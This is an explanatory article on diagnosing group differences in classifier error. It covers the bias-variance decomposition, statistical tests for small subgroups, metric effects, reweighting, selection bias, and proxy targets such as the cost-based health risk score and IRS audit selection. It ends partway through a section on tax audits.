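# Finding why a classifier makes more errors for some groups: training data, features, targets and measurement

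## What a difference in error between groups consists of

Machine-learning classifiers often make more mistakes for some groups of people than for others. A program that reads chest X-rays may miss more disease in women than in men, and a face-matching system may pick out the wrong person more often when the subject is Black. Four causes recur in research on these differences. The training data may contain too few examples from the group. The model may lack information that matters more for that group. The outcome recorded in the training data may differ from the one the model's users care about. The model's inputs may also be less accurate for the group. Each cause needs a different remedy, so developers can waste money by treating the wrong one.

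The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test the facial recognition system that British police forces run on the Police National Database. Quinn's *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias* gives the false positive identification rates, which measure how often a search turns up a wrong person: 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. According to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*, the analysts had run the system at a lower accuracy setting, and the Home Office said it had already procured a replacement algorithm. The ICO, the data protection regulator, had learned of the problem only the week before it commented, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The error rates for Asian and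 Black subjects were at least a hundred times the rate for white subjects, but the rates alone don't show whether the system had too few Asian and Black faces in its training data, worse photographs of them, or some other defect.

### Classifiers, errors and targets

A classifier is a function that uses known facts about a case to guess an unknown fact about it. In their textbook chapter *Classification*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of a bank that knows a loan applicant's income and credit history and wants to predict whether the applicant will repay. The known facts are called features, and the outcome recorded for each past case is called its label. Many classifiers first compute a score, such as a 30% chance of default, and then compare it with a threshold to produce a yes or no.

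To train a classifier, a developer gathers past cases with their labels and chooses a loss, a number that measures how bad a prediction is. Zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Squared error is the square of the difference between the model's score and the label. Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation, searches for the model with the lowest average loss on the training data. Each example counts equally in that average, so a group that supplies 5% of the examples has 5% of the weight, and nothing in the procedure requires the model to have similar error rates across groups.

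The false positive rate is the share of truly negative cases that the classifier marks positive, and the false negative rate is the share of truly positive cases that it marks negative. Moving the threshold lowers one and raises the other. Scores are calibrated if they match how often people turn out positive, so about 30% of people with a score of 0.3 should turn out positive. The error gap is the difference between two groups in the rate or size of a model's error. It depends on which error is measured, since a model can have a wide gap in false positives and almost none in false negatives.

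Unequal error is one of several senses of unfairness. *Classification* sorts the dozens of published criteria into three families, which roughly require that groups receive positive decisions at the same rate, that they have the same error rates, or that a given score means the same thing in every group. These requirements tend to conflict. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) cites a proof that no classifier can be calibrated in every group and also have equal false positive and false negative rates across groups, unless it is perfectly accurate or the outcome is equally common in all groups.

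Equal error is also a problematic goal because even the best possible classifier can make more errors for one group than another. Suppose the features place most members of one group at a 5% or 95% risk, and most members of another at 40% or 60%. The best possible classifier then errs on about 5% of the first group and 40% of the second, even with no defect in training. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) concludes from a more general argument of this kind that equal performance is an unreliable measure of fairness, even when the data represent the population well. The textbook accepts this point but still sees a use for error rates by group, because they show who is harmed by mistakes and publishing them gives developers a reason to collect better data. That seems right, and an error gap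 is a good reason to look for its cause before judging whether the classifier is fair.

The label is often not the right outcome to predict, although everything above assumes that it is. The intended target is the outcome that the model's user cares about, and the recorded target is the outcome in the data that training uses as the label. Health systems in the United States, for instance, use risk scores to pick patients for extra care. They want to know who is sickest, but the scores often predict future medical spending. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that white patients have better access to care and so incur higher costs than equally sick patients from racial minorities. Spending is therefore a misspecified target, because it differs from the intended one, and by a different amount in each group.

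### The three parts of a group's error

Chen and colleagues adapted an older statistical theory to differences in error between groups. The theory rests on a thought experiment in which the developer draws many training sets from the same population and trains a new model on each.

Suppose that 30 of every 100 people with exactly the same features as a given patient fall ill. The best possible prediction for this patient is 0.30, but its squared error still averages 0.21, because each person either falls ill (1) or does not (0). This is the irreducible error, which Chen and colleagues call noise. Now suppose that half of the training sets produce a model that predicts 0.30 for this patient, and the other half produce one that predicts 0.50. The average prediction is 0.40, which is 0.10 too high; the square of that, 0.01, is the statistical bias. Each prediction is also 0.10 away from the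 average prediction, and the square of that, again 0.01, is the variance. The three parts add up to 0.23, the average squared error over all the training sets and outcomes.

Averaging over everyone in a group gives the same sum for the group:

error of a group = irreducible error + statistical bias + variance

Subtracting one group's sum from the other's gives the gap:

error gap = difference in irreducible error + difference in statistical bias + difference in variance

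Each component of the difference in error can be positive or negative, so the components can cancel. Two groups with the same total error may therefore have different problems, for instance when one has noisier outcomes and the other has too few examples.

For zero-one loss, and for false positive and false negative rates, the irreducible and variance terms are multiplied by factors that can be negative. Domingos explains why in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition*. When the most common prediction over the training sets is not the best one, variation between training sets makes some models right by chance, which lowers the error.

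An invented example with squared error shows what the decomposition is good for. Group A's error is 0.12 and group B's is 0.20.

| Part of the error | Group A | Group B | Difference | What could remove the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreducible error | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.03 | New features, or more accurate ones, that help to predict B's outcomes |
| Statistical bias | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | A model flexible enough to fit both groups |
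| Variance | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 | More training examples from B |
| Total | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.08 | |

Suppose the developer collects enough additional examples from B to reduce its variance to 0.01, and nothing else changes. B's error falls to 0.17 and the gap to 0.05. If a better-suited model also reduces B's statistical bias to 0.01, B's error falls to 0.15, compared with 0.12 for the other group. (In practice, a more flexible model tends to have higher variance, so this second step may undo some of the reduction in variance.) Collecting more records with the same columns won't remove the remaining gap of 0.03. Chen and colleagues prove that, without new information, closing it requires accepting more statistical bias or variance than the best possible model would have.

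In the table, most of B's error (0.13 of 0.20) is irreducible, but most of the gap between the groups (0.05 of 0.08) comes from statistical bias and variance, which better training data and a better model could remove. Someone who looked only at how hard B's cases are to predict might wrongly conclude that little of the gap can be removed.

Testing a deployed model shows the total difference in error between groups, but not how much of it comes from statistical bias, variance or irreducible error. Chen and colleagues, who applied this decomposition to predictions of income, hospital deaths and book ratings, point out that a developer can estimate variance by retraining on resampled data, but that irreducible error and statistical bias are hard to estimate when the features are numerous or continuous. The decomposition is therefore more useful for deciding which experiments to run than for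 measuring each component. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar but coarser distinction, between discrimination inherent in the data distribution and discrimination that comes from decisions made in developing the model.

### Where the four causes fall

When the training data contains too few examples from a group, the model's predictions for that group have higher variance, because a few unusual cases can greatly change the predictions for everyone similar to them. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) derives a variance term for each group that shrinks as the sample grows, and a second term that arises when one model has to compromise between the best predictors for each group.

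Scarcity can also raise statistical bias through that compromise. Suppose a test result signals disease above 50 in group A and above 60 in group B, and a model can use only one cut-off. If 95% of the examples come from A, training will set the cut-off close to 50, and B will get false alarms. Ten times as much data in the same proportions would not move the cut-off. A larger share of B would raise it, but the model would then miss some disease in A. A model with a separate cut-off for each group would remove the conflict. If 50 were the right cut-off for both groups, B would lose little by being the minority, a point that Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023) make with a similar illustration in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*. They add that a flexible model may fail to find the right rule for a minority even when it could represent that rule. Under-representation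 can therefore affect statistical bias, variance or neither, but never irreducible error.

The difference in error between groups also depends on the size of the model. Moisescu-Pareja and Dohmatob (2026), in *New Multiple Descent Phenomena Induced by Heterogeneous Data*, analysed a simple network trained on pooled data from two groups. The groups had the same true relation between features and outcome and no noise in their labels, and differed only in the spread of their features. As the network grew, each group's error fell and rose more than once, with an extra peak where the network's width roughly matched the number of examples from the group with the larger spread. The peak was much higher for that group in absolute terms. The setting is idealised, but experiments on two standard image collections showed the same pattern. A gap in error may therefore not be due to the data alone, since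 a larger or smaller model trained on the same records might have shown a different one.

Missing features raise irreducible error. Chen and colleagues treat noise in the outcome as the effect of unobserved variables, so recording some of them would reduce even the best possible model's error. Error differs between groups when those variables matter more in one group. Petersen and colleagues give the example of hormone levels, which fluctuate more in women and are relevant to many diagnoses. Without hormone data, the same diagnosis is harder to predict for women than for men.

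Measurement error in the inputs works in the same way, because a noisy feature carries less information than an accurate one. For example, breast tissue partly hides the chest in a frontal X-ray. In *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, Khani and Liang (2019) show that omitting a feature is equivalent to measuring it with noise of infinite variance, and that a gap in error between groups caused by noisy features can persist even with unlimited data.

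The best way to interpret a noisy measurement depends on the group, since a surprisingly high value is more believable in a group where high values are common. A model without access to group membership has to treat the measurement the same way for everyone, which can make its predictions worse. Chen and colleagues define the best prediction with group membership known, so by their definitions this added error counts as statistical bias. Part of a gap caused by measurement error or an omitted feature can therefore belong in a second row of the table. The table's matching of causes to parts of the decomposition is a good first guess, but it isn't one-to-one.

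The decomposition does not capture the problem of a misspecified target. In practice, a developer computes every term against the recorded target, so if that target is the wrong outcome, all three terms can be small and equal between groups while the model fails one group badly. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* recounts that classifiers in the medical spending case predicted cost, the recorded target, about equally well for Black and White patients, but choosing patients by predicted cost still disadvantaged the Black patients.

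Petersen and colleagues write their version of the formula with the true outcome in place of the recorded one, so in theory a wrong target shows up, mainly as statistical bias. But the true outcome is usually unrecorded, and if the test data share the systematic errors of the training data, testing cannot reveal them. In *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, Tal (2023) objects for a related reason to judging a medical model's accuracy by how well it matches its labels, because even flawless labels may describe a different outcome from the one doctors mean. In *Conscientious Classification*, d'Alessandro, O'Neil and LaGatta (2019) also classify stand-in targets as a misspecification of the problem, separate from having too little data on a group. Chen and colleagues state that historical bias in labels is outside the scope of their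 work, so their method can explain a gap only after someone has checked by other means that the label is worth predicting.

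## Confirming that the difference is real

Disaggregated evaluation means measuring a model's performance separately for each group. A gap in the results may come from chance, the choice of metric, some other difference between the groups, or how cases got into the test data. Groups that are too broad can also hide a gap. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) judge that most well-known evaluations are exploratory, because a conclusive one has to account for every factor that affects performance. An investigator should work through these possibilities before looking for a cause, starting with chance, which is the easiest to check.

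### Chance in a small test set

Suppose a classifier finds 1,740 of the 2,000 sick people in a large group (87%) and 48 of the 60 sick people in a small one (80%). This rate, the share of truly positive cases that the classifier marks positive, is its sensitivity, and it is 7 points lower in the small group. The standard error of a rate p measured on n cases is √(p(1 − p)/n), and for a difference between two groups the squared standard errors add up:

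standard error = √(0.80 × 0.20/60 + 0.87 × 0.13/2,000) = √(0.00267 + 0.00006) = 0.052

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which here means from a gap of 3 points in the small group's favour to a gap of 17 points against it. The data are therefore consistent with both no difference and a very serious one. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from having only 60 sick people in the small group. Doubling the large group would hardly narrow the interval, but with 240 sick people in the small group and the same rates, it would run from about 2 to 12 points and exclude zero. The precision depends on the number of sick people in the sample, and if 5% of the small group is sick, finding 60 of them means testing 1,200 people.

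The simple formula is unreliable for very small groups and for rates near 0% or 100%. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), a toolbox for testing medical imaging models, uses Wilson intervals for rates, which are more reliable in small samples. In the example, the Wilson interval for the small group's sensitivity is 68% to 88%.

An audit that ignores sampling error can flag gaps that are due to chance and miss gaps that are real. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) trained models on 20 random splits of two standard datasets, COMPAS (criminal defendants in Florida) and Adult (incomes from the US census), and compared how often each subgroup received the favourable prediction. A common rule that flags any gap above 10 percentage points flagged one small COMPAS subgroup in about half of the splits and cleared it in the rest. In a large Adult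 subgroup, the same rule missed a statistically significant gap. Some groups are too small for any test to detect a disadvantage. If a model gives 90% of all people the unfavourable prediction, a group needs at least 35 members to show a significant disadvantage, even if every member gets that prediction.

A nonsignificant result is weak evidence that a small group has no gap. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) describes a simulation with a true 15-point gap in sensitivity. The test detected the gap about 9% of the time in subgroups with 5 positive cases, 52% of the time with 30, and 95% of the time with 120. The paper recommends treating undetected gaps in small groups as unresolved. An investigator can then collect more data, combine groups, or look for other evidence, such as which features the model uses and how staff apply its output.

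It is often more useful to ask whether the whole interval lies within a gap the user could tolerate. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) reports a company's test of its own software for reviewing treatment requests. The company set a tolerance of 5 points and found differences in error of at most 1 point by sex, age, socioeconomic status and race, with every interval inside the tolerance. But the interval for race was much wider because the test had fewer patients from one racial group, and the company did not count that comparison as evidence of parity.

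Testing many subgroups makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no true gaps, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each subgroup's p-value has to be 0.25% or lower. Sutariya and Petersen use a slightly less strict version, Holm–Bonferroni, which applies that limit only to the smallest p-value and relaxes it step by step for the others. They also warn against choosing which subgroups to test after seeing the results, since no correction accounts for that.

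All of these intervals treat the model as fixed. Retraining on resampled data tests whether the gap belongs to the training procedure or only to the one model it happened to produce. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained 101 models on resampled data for each of ten splits. Individual models had very different error rates for the same group, but averaged over the models, the gap in false positive rates between white and non-white defendants in COMPAS was only 2.1 points, with a standard deviation of 1.8. Gaps on most other benchmarks were also close to zero. Adult was an exception, with a false negative rate 6.3 points higher for men than for women. Cooper and colleagues conclude that many published gaps are unreliable, which seems a fair criticism of research that relies on a handful of models. But a hospital or a court uses one model, and a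 gap in that model harms people even if retraining would have removed it.

### Metrics that move with prevalence or threshold

A gap that is too large to be due to chance may still reflect the metric more than the model. For example, a model might give everyone a risk of either 20% or 60%, mark those above 50% as positive, and be perfectly calibrated in both groups. Each group has 1,000 members, but group B has more high-risk members.

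| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 20% risk | 800 | 400 |
| People with a 60% risk | 200 | 600 |
| Prevalence | 28% | 44% |
| False positive rate | 80 of 720 (11%) | 240 of 560 (43%) |
| False negative rate | 160 of 280 (57%) | 80 of 440 (18%) |
| Accuracy | 76% | 68% |
| AUROC | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The model treats a given risk the same way in both groups, yet the false positive rate is almost four times as high in B. The last row is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one (ties count half). The model is less accurate for B but has a slightly higher AUROC there.

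Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Error rates average over everyone on one side of a threshold, but whether the threshold is fair depends on the outcomes of people close to it. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, used 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina to show that this problem can mislead tests that compare how often decisions about each group succeed. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) applies the argument to predictions of violent reoffending in the COMPAS data. Police rearrested 21% of Black defendants for violent offences and 12% of white defendants. A model's AUROC was almost the same for both groups (0.76 and 0.75), but at a single threshold the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. When the researchers deliberately made the scores for Black defendants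 less informative, the false positive rates became equal only once that group's AUROC had fallen to 0.57, barely better than guessing.

The paper argues that if a given error is equally harmful for everyone, applying a single threshold to accurate risk estimates gives the best decisions, and unequal error rates are not a reason to reject it. The argument depends on both assumptions, and estimates based on rearrest may be inaccurate because rearrest is an imperfect record of reoffending. Calibration alone doesn't show that estimates are accurate. In the paper's example, a bank scores loan applicants only by postcode. If Black and white applicants from the same postcode default equally often, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can use them to reject creditworthy Black applicants who live in areas with high default rates.

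When this problem is present, error rates at the threshold differ between groups, but calibration and AUROC are similar. Sutariya and Petersen found this pattern in a model that reads chest X-rays. For the label "no finding", the model's specificity (the share of truly negative cases it marked negative) at one threshold differed significantly between racial groups, but its AUROC did not. In a second model, for skin lesions, accuracy differed significantly between subgroups, mostly because malignant lesions were more common in some subgroups.

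A gap of this kind can occur with or without a defect, and in either case healthy people in group B face many more false alarms. A missing feature is one defect that can produce the gap, because uninformative features push everyone's predicted risk towards the group average.

### Other characteristics of the groups

Groups that differ in race or sex usually differ in other ways too, and one of those differences may explain the gap in error rates. The US standards agency NIST found that face-recognition systems missed more true matches for Asian people than for Black or white people. Barocas and colleagues point out that, according to NIST's report, this may be because the time between the two photographs in each pair differed between the groups.

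In medicine, age is an obvious possible explanation for a gap in accuracy between groups. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that detects an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. Its accuracy was 91% for patients up to 60 and 84% for older patients. Suppose these figures held in both group A and group B, but 80% of A's patients and only 30% of B's were 60 or younger. Accuracy would be 0.8 × 91% + 0.2 × 84% = 89.6% in A and 0.3 × 91% + 0.7 × 84% = 86.1% in B. Age would explain the whole gap of 3.5 percentage points.

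To check whether age explains the gap, the investigator reweights A's patients so that their ages match B's. Each younger patient in A counts 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 times and each older one 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 times. A's accuracy becomes 86.1% and the gap disappears. If part of the gap had remained, age could not have fully explained it.

Pfohl and colleagues do this for many characteristics at once. They train a second model to predict group membership from those characteristics, and weight everyone in the population by their predicted probability of belonging to the group under study. They then compare the classifier's performance on the weighted population with its performance on the group. Because the weights are probabilities, they can't exceed 1, which avoids the very large weights that dividing by a small probability would produce.

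When a gap disappears after reweighting, patients in B still get worse predictions, and the investigator has learned only to look at age next. Reweighting also can't show whether older patients' cases are hard to predict or the model fits those patients badly. Testing under uniform conditions to avoid this problem can hide a real difference. Barocas and colleagues note that poor lighting reduces face detection performance more for people with darker skin, so a test with only well-lit photographs would miss that difference.

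### Causal assumptions and unrepresentative test data

Which characteristics to reweight depends on how the groups differ. Pfohl and colleagues describe the possibilities with causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. Sometimes the features cause the outcome, as smoking causes lung disease, and sometimes the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes a shadow on an X-ray. Groups can differ in two simple ways in each case, which gives four kinds of shift.

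The table shows which fairness criterion the best possible model is sure to meet in each case. Sufficiency requires a given score to mean the same thing in every group, and separation requires error rates to be equal across groups at every threshold.

| Shift | How the groups differ | Best model without group membership | Best model with group membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | In their features. One group smokes more, but smoking is equally harmful in both. | Sufficiency | Sufficiency |
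| Outcome | In the risk at given features. Both smoke equally, but one also breathes dust that nobody recorded. | Neither | Sufficiency |
| Label | In how common the disease is. It looks the same on an X-ray in both. | Separation | Sufficiency |
| Presentation | In how the disease looks. It is equally common in both. | Neither | Sufficiency |

The graphs also imply that reweighting by the features should remove a performance gap under covariate shift. Under label shift, reweighting by the outcome should remove it, provided that the model does not use group membership. For the best model that does use group membership, matching the distribution of scores is enough in all four cases. Real groups may differ in several of these ways at once.

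Pfohl and colleagues applied the method to Californian census data, comparing racial and ethnic groups on two tasks: predicting whether a working adult earned more than $50,000 (about 950,000 records) and predicting whether a person on a low income had public health insurance (about 730,000). In the income task, adding group membership to the features improved predictions only slightly, and differences in the features explained much of the gap, roughly as expected under covariate shift. In the insurance task, adding group membership improved predictions for nearly every group, and the features generally did not explain the gaps. Something missing from the features therefore affects insurance coverage and differs between these groups. The true causal graph is unknown for both tasks, so although the results can be evidence against an assumption such as covariate shift, they cannot establish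 the real causes.

In the income task, a model without group membership as a feature violated sufficiency for the smallest group, which combined American Indians, Alaska Natives, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders (8,910 records). Adding group membership did not fix this, but training a separate model for each group did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the group may have been too small a part of the data for the shared model to fit it well.

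Test data often don't represent the people the model will serve, although the discussion so far has assumed that they do. This happens when a selection process determines who enters the data. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a system that identifies faces only after another program has detected them. Testing the system only on photographs with detected faces leaves out everyone the detection program missed.

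Selection is most harmful when it depends jointly on the outcome and the group. Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 people with identical features, of whom 200 are ill. In group A, half of the ill and half of the healthy visit a hospital, so 100 of the 500 people in its records are ill, or 20%. In group B, half of the healthy but only a quarter of the ill visit, so 50 of 450 are ill, or 11%. A model trained on these records with group membership as a feature will predict 11% for B, although the true figure is 20%. If the investigator tests it on other records from the same hospital, it will look perfectly calibrated in both groups.

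Pfohl and colleagues work out when this happens. If selection depends only on the features, the group or both, the best model that uses group membership stays calibrated in the full population. If selection depends only on the outcome, the scores are wrong, but a given score still means the same thing in every group. If it depends on the outcome together with the features or the group, the meaning of a score may differ between groups. Reweighting and calibration tests on the selected data can't reveal the problem, because those data don't include the people who weren't selected. The investigator needs outside information, such as a population survey, or at least an explicit assumption about who is absent and why.

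### Groups that are too broad

A test can also miss a real gap. Barocas and colleagues describe the best-known case, the Gender Shades study, which tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The programs made more errors on darker-skinned women than on women overall or on darker-skinned people overall, so testing by sex and by skin tone separately would have understated the problem.

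Combining recorded characteristics helps only if someone recorded the right ones. Bissoto and colleagues looked for unlabelled groups in 223,228 chest X-rays. They described each image using numerical features from a general-purpose image model and the heart classifier's score, then used a clustering algorithm to sort the images into 15 groups. They formed the groups on one part of the data and measured performance on a separate test set of 22,281 images, with Wilson intervals and a Bonferroni correction.

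Sensitivity ranged from 0.10 to 0.98 across the discovered groups, compared with 0.39 to 0.60 across groups defined by recorded characteristics such as sex, race and the angle of the X-ray. In 7 of the 15 discovered groups, sensitivity differed significantly from that in the remaining images. Some groups were easy to interpret. The one with a sensitivity of 0.10 contained mostly men with a high body mass index, and another contained many patients with pacemakers. Others had no explanation in the available records.

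The share of patients with an enlarged heart also varied between the discovered groups, from 8% to 61%. Bissoto and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the variation in accuracy, but argue that it can't explain the variation in sensitivity and AUROC, which don't depend on prevalence. This argument is only partly convincing, because sensitivity at a fixed threshold does depend on how risks are spread within a group, as in the example with two risk levels. The clustering also used the classifier's own scores, so a cluster of high-scoring images will have high sensitivity almost by construction. The group with a sensitivity of 0.98 was such a cluster, and its specificity was only 0.02, meaning the classifier marked nearly everyone in it positive. AUROC, which ranged from 0.67 to 0.89, is better evidence, but grouping images with similar scores can lower it too, and only one group's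 AUROC differed significantly from the rest.

The discovered groups also depend on the method used to find them. When Bissoto and colleagues used an image model trained on biomedical data, the gaps were about as large, but more of the groups were associated with lung disease. Discovered groups are therefore best treated as hypotheses to test. An investigator can ask a radiologist what the images in a poorly performing group have in common, define the group by that characteristic, and check whether the gap appears in new data with enough positive cases.

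These checks all compare predictions with the recorded target. If that target is misspecified, a model can pass them all and still fail a group badly.

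## Checking whether the model predicts the right outcome

The investigator should check the recorded target before the inputs or the training sample, because every other test depends on it. A developer tests whether more data would help by adding examples and measuring how far the predictions are from the labels, and tests for a missing feature by adding it and measuring the same distance. Petersen and colleagues warn that such diagnostic methods all rely on correct labels. If the labels record the wrong outcome, adding data and features may only make the model better at predicting that outcome.

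A wrong target can hide a problem completely, as an invented example shows. A clinic wants to enrol patients whose need for care is at least 8 on a scale from 1 to 12. It has no record of need, so it trains a model to predict cost in thousands of dollars. In group A, cost equals need. Patients in group B cost 25% less at the same need, because they live further from the clinic and get less treatment. The model predicts cost perfectly, and the clinic enrols everyone with a predicted cost of at least 8. Patients in group B reach that cost only at a need of about 10.7 (8/0.75), so the clinic misses those whose need is at least 8 but below that level.

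Suppose each group has 100 patients at every whole-number level of need, so 500 patients in each group should get a place. The clinic enrols all 500 from A, but only the 200 from B at levels 11 and 12.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost at a need of 10 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Lowest need that qualifies | 8 | 10.7 |
| Errors measured against cost | 0% | 0% |
| Patients with a need of at least 8 whom the clinic misses | 0% | 60% |

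The model's error rate against the recorded target is zero for both groups, so a training method that forced equal error rates would leave it unchanged.

### How a label can be wrong

Random label noise consists of mistakes that are equally likely for every case in a group, such as typing errors. It can create an apparent accuracy gap between groups where none exists. Suppose a model is right about 90% of patients in both group A and group B, but a random 5% of A's test labels and 20% of B's are wrong. Measured accuracy is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 86% in A and 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 74% in B. Petersen and colleagues cite research on chest X-ray collections that found the most label noise in the oldest patients, so random noise may explain part of an accuracy gap between age groups in those collections.

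A model trained on randomly noisy labels may still learn the correct dividing line between ill and healthy patients at a cut-off of 50%, although it needs more examples. But at other cut-offs, label errors can change who is classed as high-risk. If a random 20% of group B's labels are wrong, people in B with a true risk of 10% will have positive labels 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 26% of the time. A model that can identify members of B will learn to give these people a score of 26%, and a hospital with a cut-off of 20% will treat them as high-risk.

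Group-dependent label errors go in one direction, such as missed diagnoses, and affect one group more. Suppose doctors diagnose a disease in 90% of ill patients in group A but only 60% in group B. Two patients with the same 50% risk of the disease, one from each group, will then have a 45% and a 30% chance of a recorded diagnosis, and the model will learn that difference. Petersen and colleagues give the example of coronary microvascular dysfunction, a disease of the heart's small vessels that doctors are thought to miss mainly in women.

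A proxy outcome is an accurate record of something other than the intended target. In the clinic example, every bill may be correct, so cleaning the data would not help. The harm arises because the same level of need leads to different costs in different groups. If costs were 25% lower for everyone, the clinic could lower its cut-off to 6.

Finally, an earlier decision may determine whose outcomes anyone sees. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) gives two examples: courts observe misconduct before trial only among defendants they release, and lenders observe repayment only on loans they make. Unlike the hospital example in the previous section, where some people were missing from the records altogether, the records here include everyone's features but lack some people's outcomes.

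Suppose 100 loan applicants from each of two groups, A and B, have the same recorded features, and 30 in each group would default. A loan officer approves 80 applicants from A more or less at random, and 24 of them default. From B the officer approves only 40, choosing people who bring a guarantor, and 4 of them default. The bank's records show default rates of 30% in A and 10% in B. If the bank assumes nothing about the rejected applicants, it can conclude only that the true rate is between 24% and 44% in A and between 4% and 64% in B.

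Even ranges this wide can be useful. For certain measures of accuracy and fairness, Liu and colleagues show that an analyst can sometimes find another model that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. To get a single estimate, they assume that people with the same recorded features have similar outcomes, whether or not those outcomes were observed, and that every kind of person had some chance of selection. In the bank example, the first assumption would give B a default rate of 10%, which is wrong because the officer used information about guarantors that the bank did not record.

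### Health costs as a stand-in for need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known study of a proxy outcome. It examined one of the commercial programs that score patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. By industry estimates, such programs score about 200 million people a year. The program used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and past costs but not race, to predict a patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital studied automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for enrolment and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

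The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Obermeyer and colleagues had the program's inputs, scores and target, as well as the patients' later health records, so they could compare Black and white patients with the same score on two outcomes: the cost the program predicted and the illness the hospital cared about. Outsiders rarely get such data for a commercial model.

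| Patients with the same score | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Cost the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost the following year, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Black and white patients with the same score had roughly equal costs, so the program predicted what it was trained to predict. But at the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than white patients. At a given score, laboratory results and vital signs also showed worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, anaemia and cholesterol among Black patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. They had less inpatient surgery and fewer specialist visits, but more emergency care and dialysis. A perfect prediction of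 cost would therefore still understate their illness.

To measure the effect on selection, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The calculation used the number of conditions each patient actually had that year, which nobody knows in advance, so a hospital would not get this widely quoted result by changing the label.

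A second experiment is a better guide to that. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models on the same features, again without race, and changed only the target. They then looked at the highest-scoring 3% of patients in held-out data.

| Target | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
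| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the selected group. The new model predicted cost less accurately, which matters to a health system that runs the programme partly to save money.

Doctors who saw the scores corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

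The researchers took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Replacing the cost target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The manufacturer and the researchers planned to build a better version for a future release.

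On the day the article appeared, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group about the product, Impact Pro. According to Government Technology, they asked the company to show that the program was not racially discriminatory or to stop using it. The company replied that the researchers had confirmed that its model was highly predictive of cost. That was true, but it did not answer the criticism, because no one had disputed the accuracy of the cost predictions. The 84% reduction is good evidence that a new label can fix most of the problem in a test, but neither that result nor the plan shows that hospitals now use a corrected score.

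### Tax audits and knee pain

The US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), faces a similar choice of target when it decides whom to audit. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, studied about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for the 2014 tax year. The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. They calculated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

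Much of the difference arose among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for workers on low incomes. The IRS keeps its selection methods confidential, but according to government documents, its main program for auditing these claimants looks for wrongly claimed refundable credits, a type of credit that the government pays out even if the person owes no tax. Claimants can also underpay by hiding income, and a target based on wrongly claimed credits captures only part of that underpayment.

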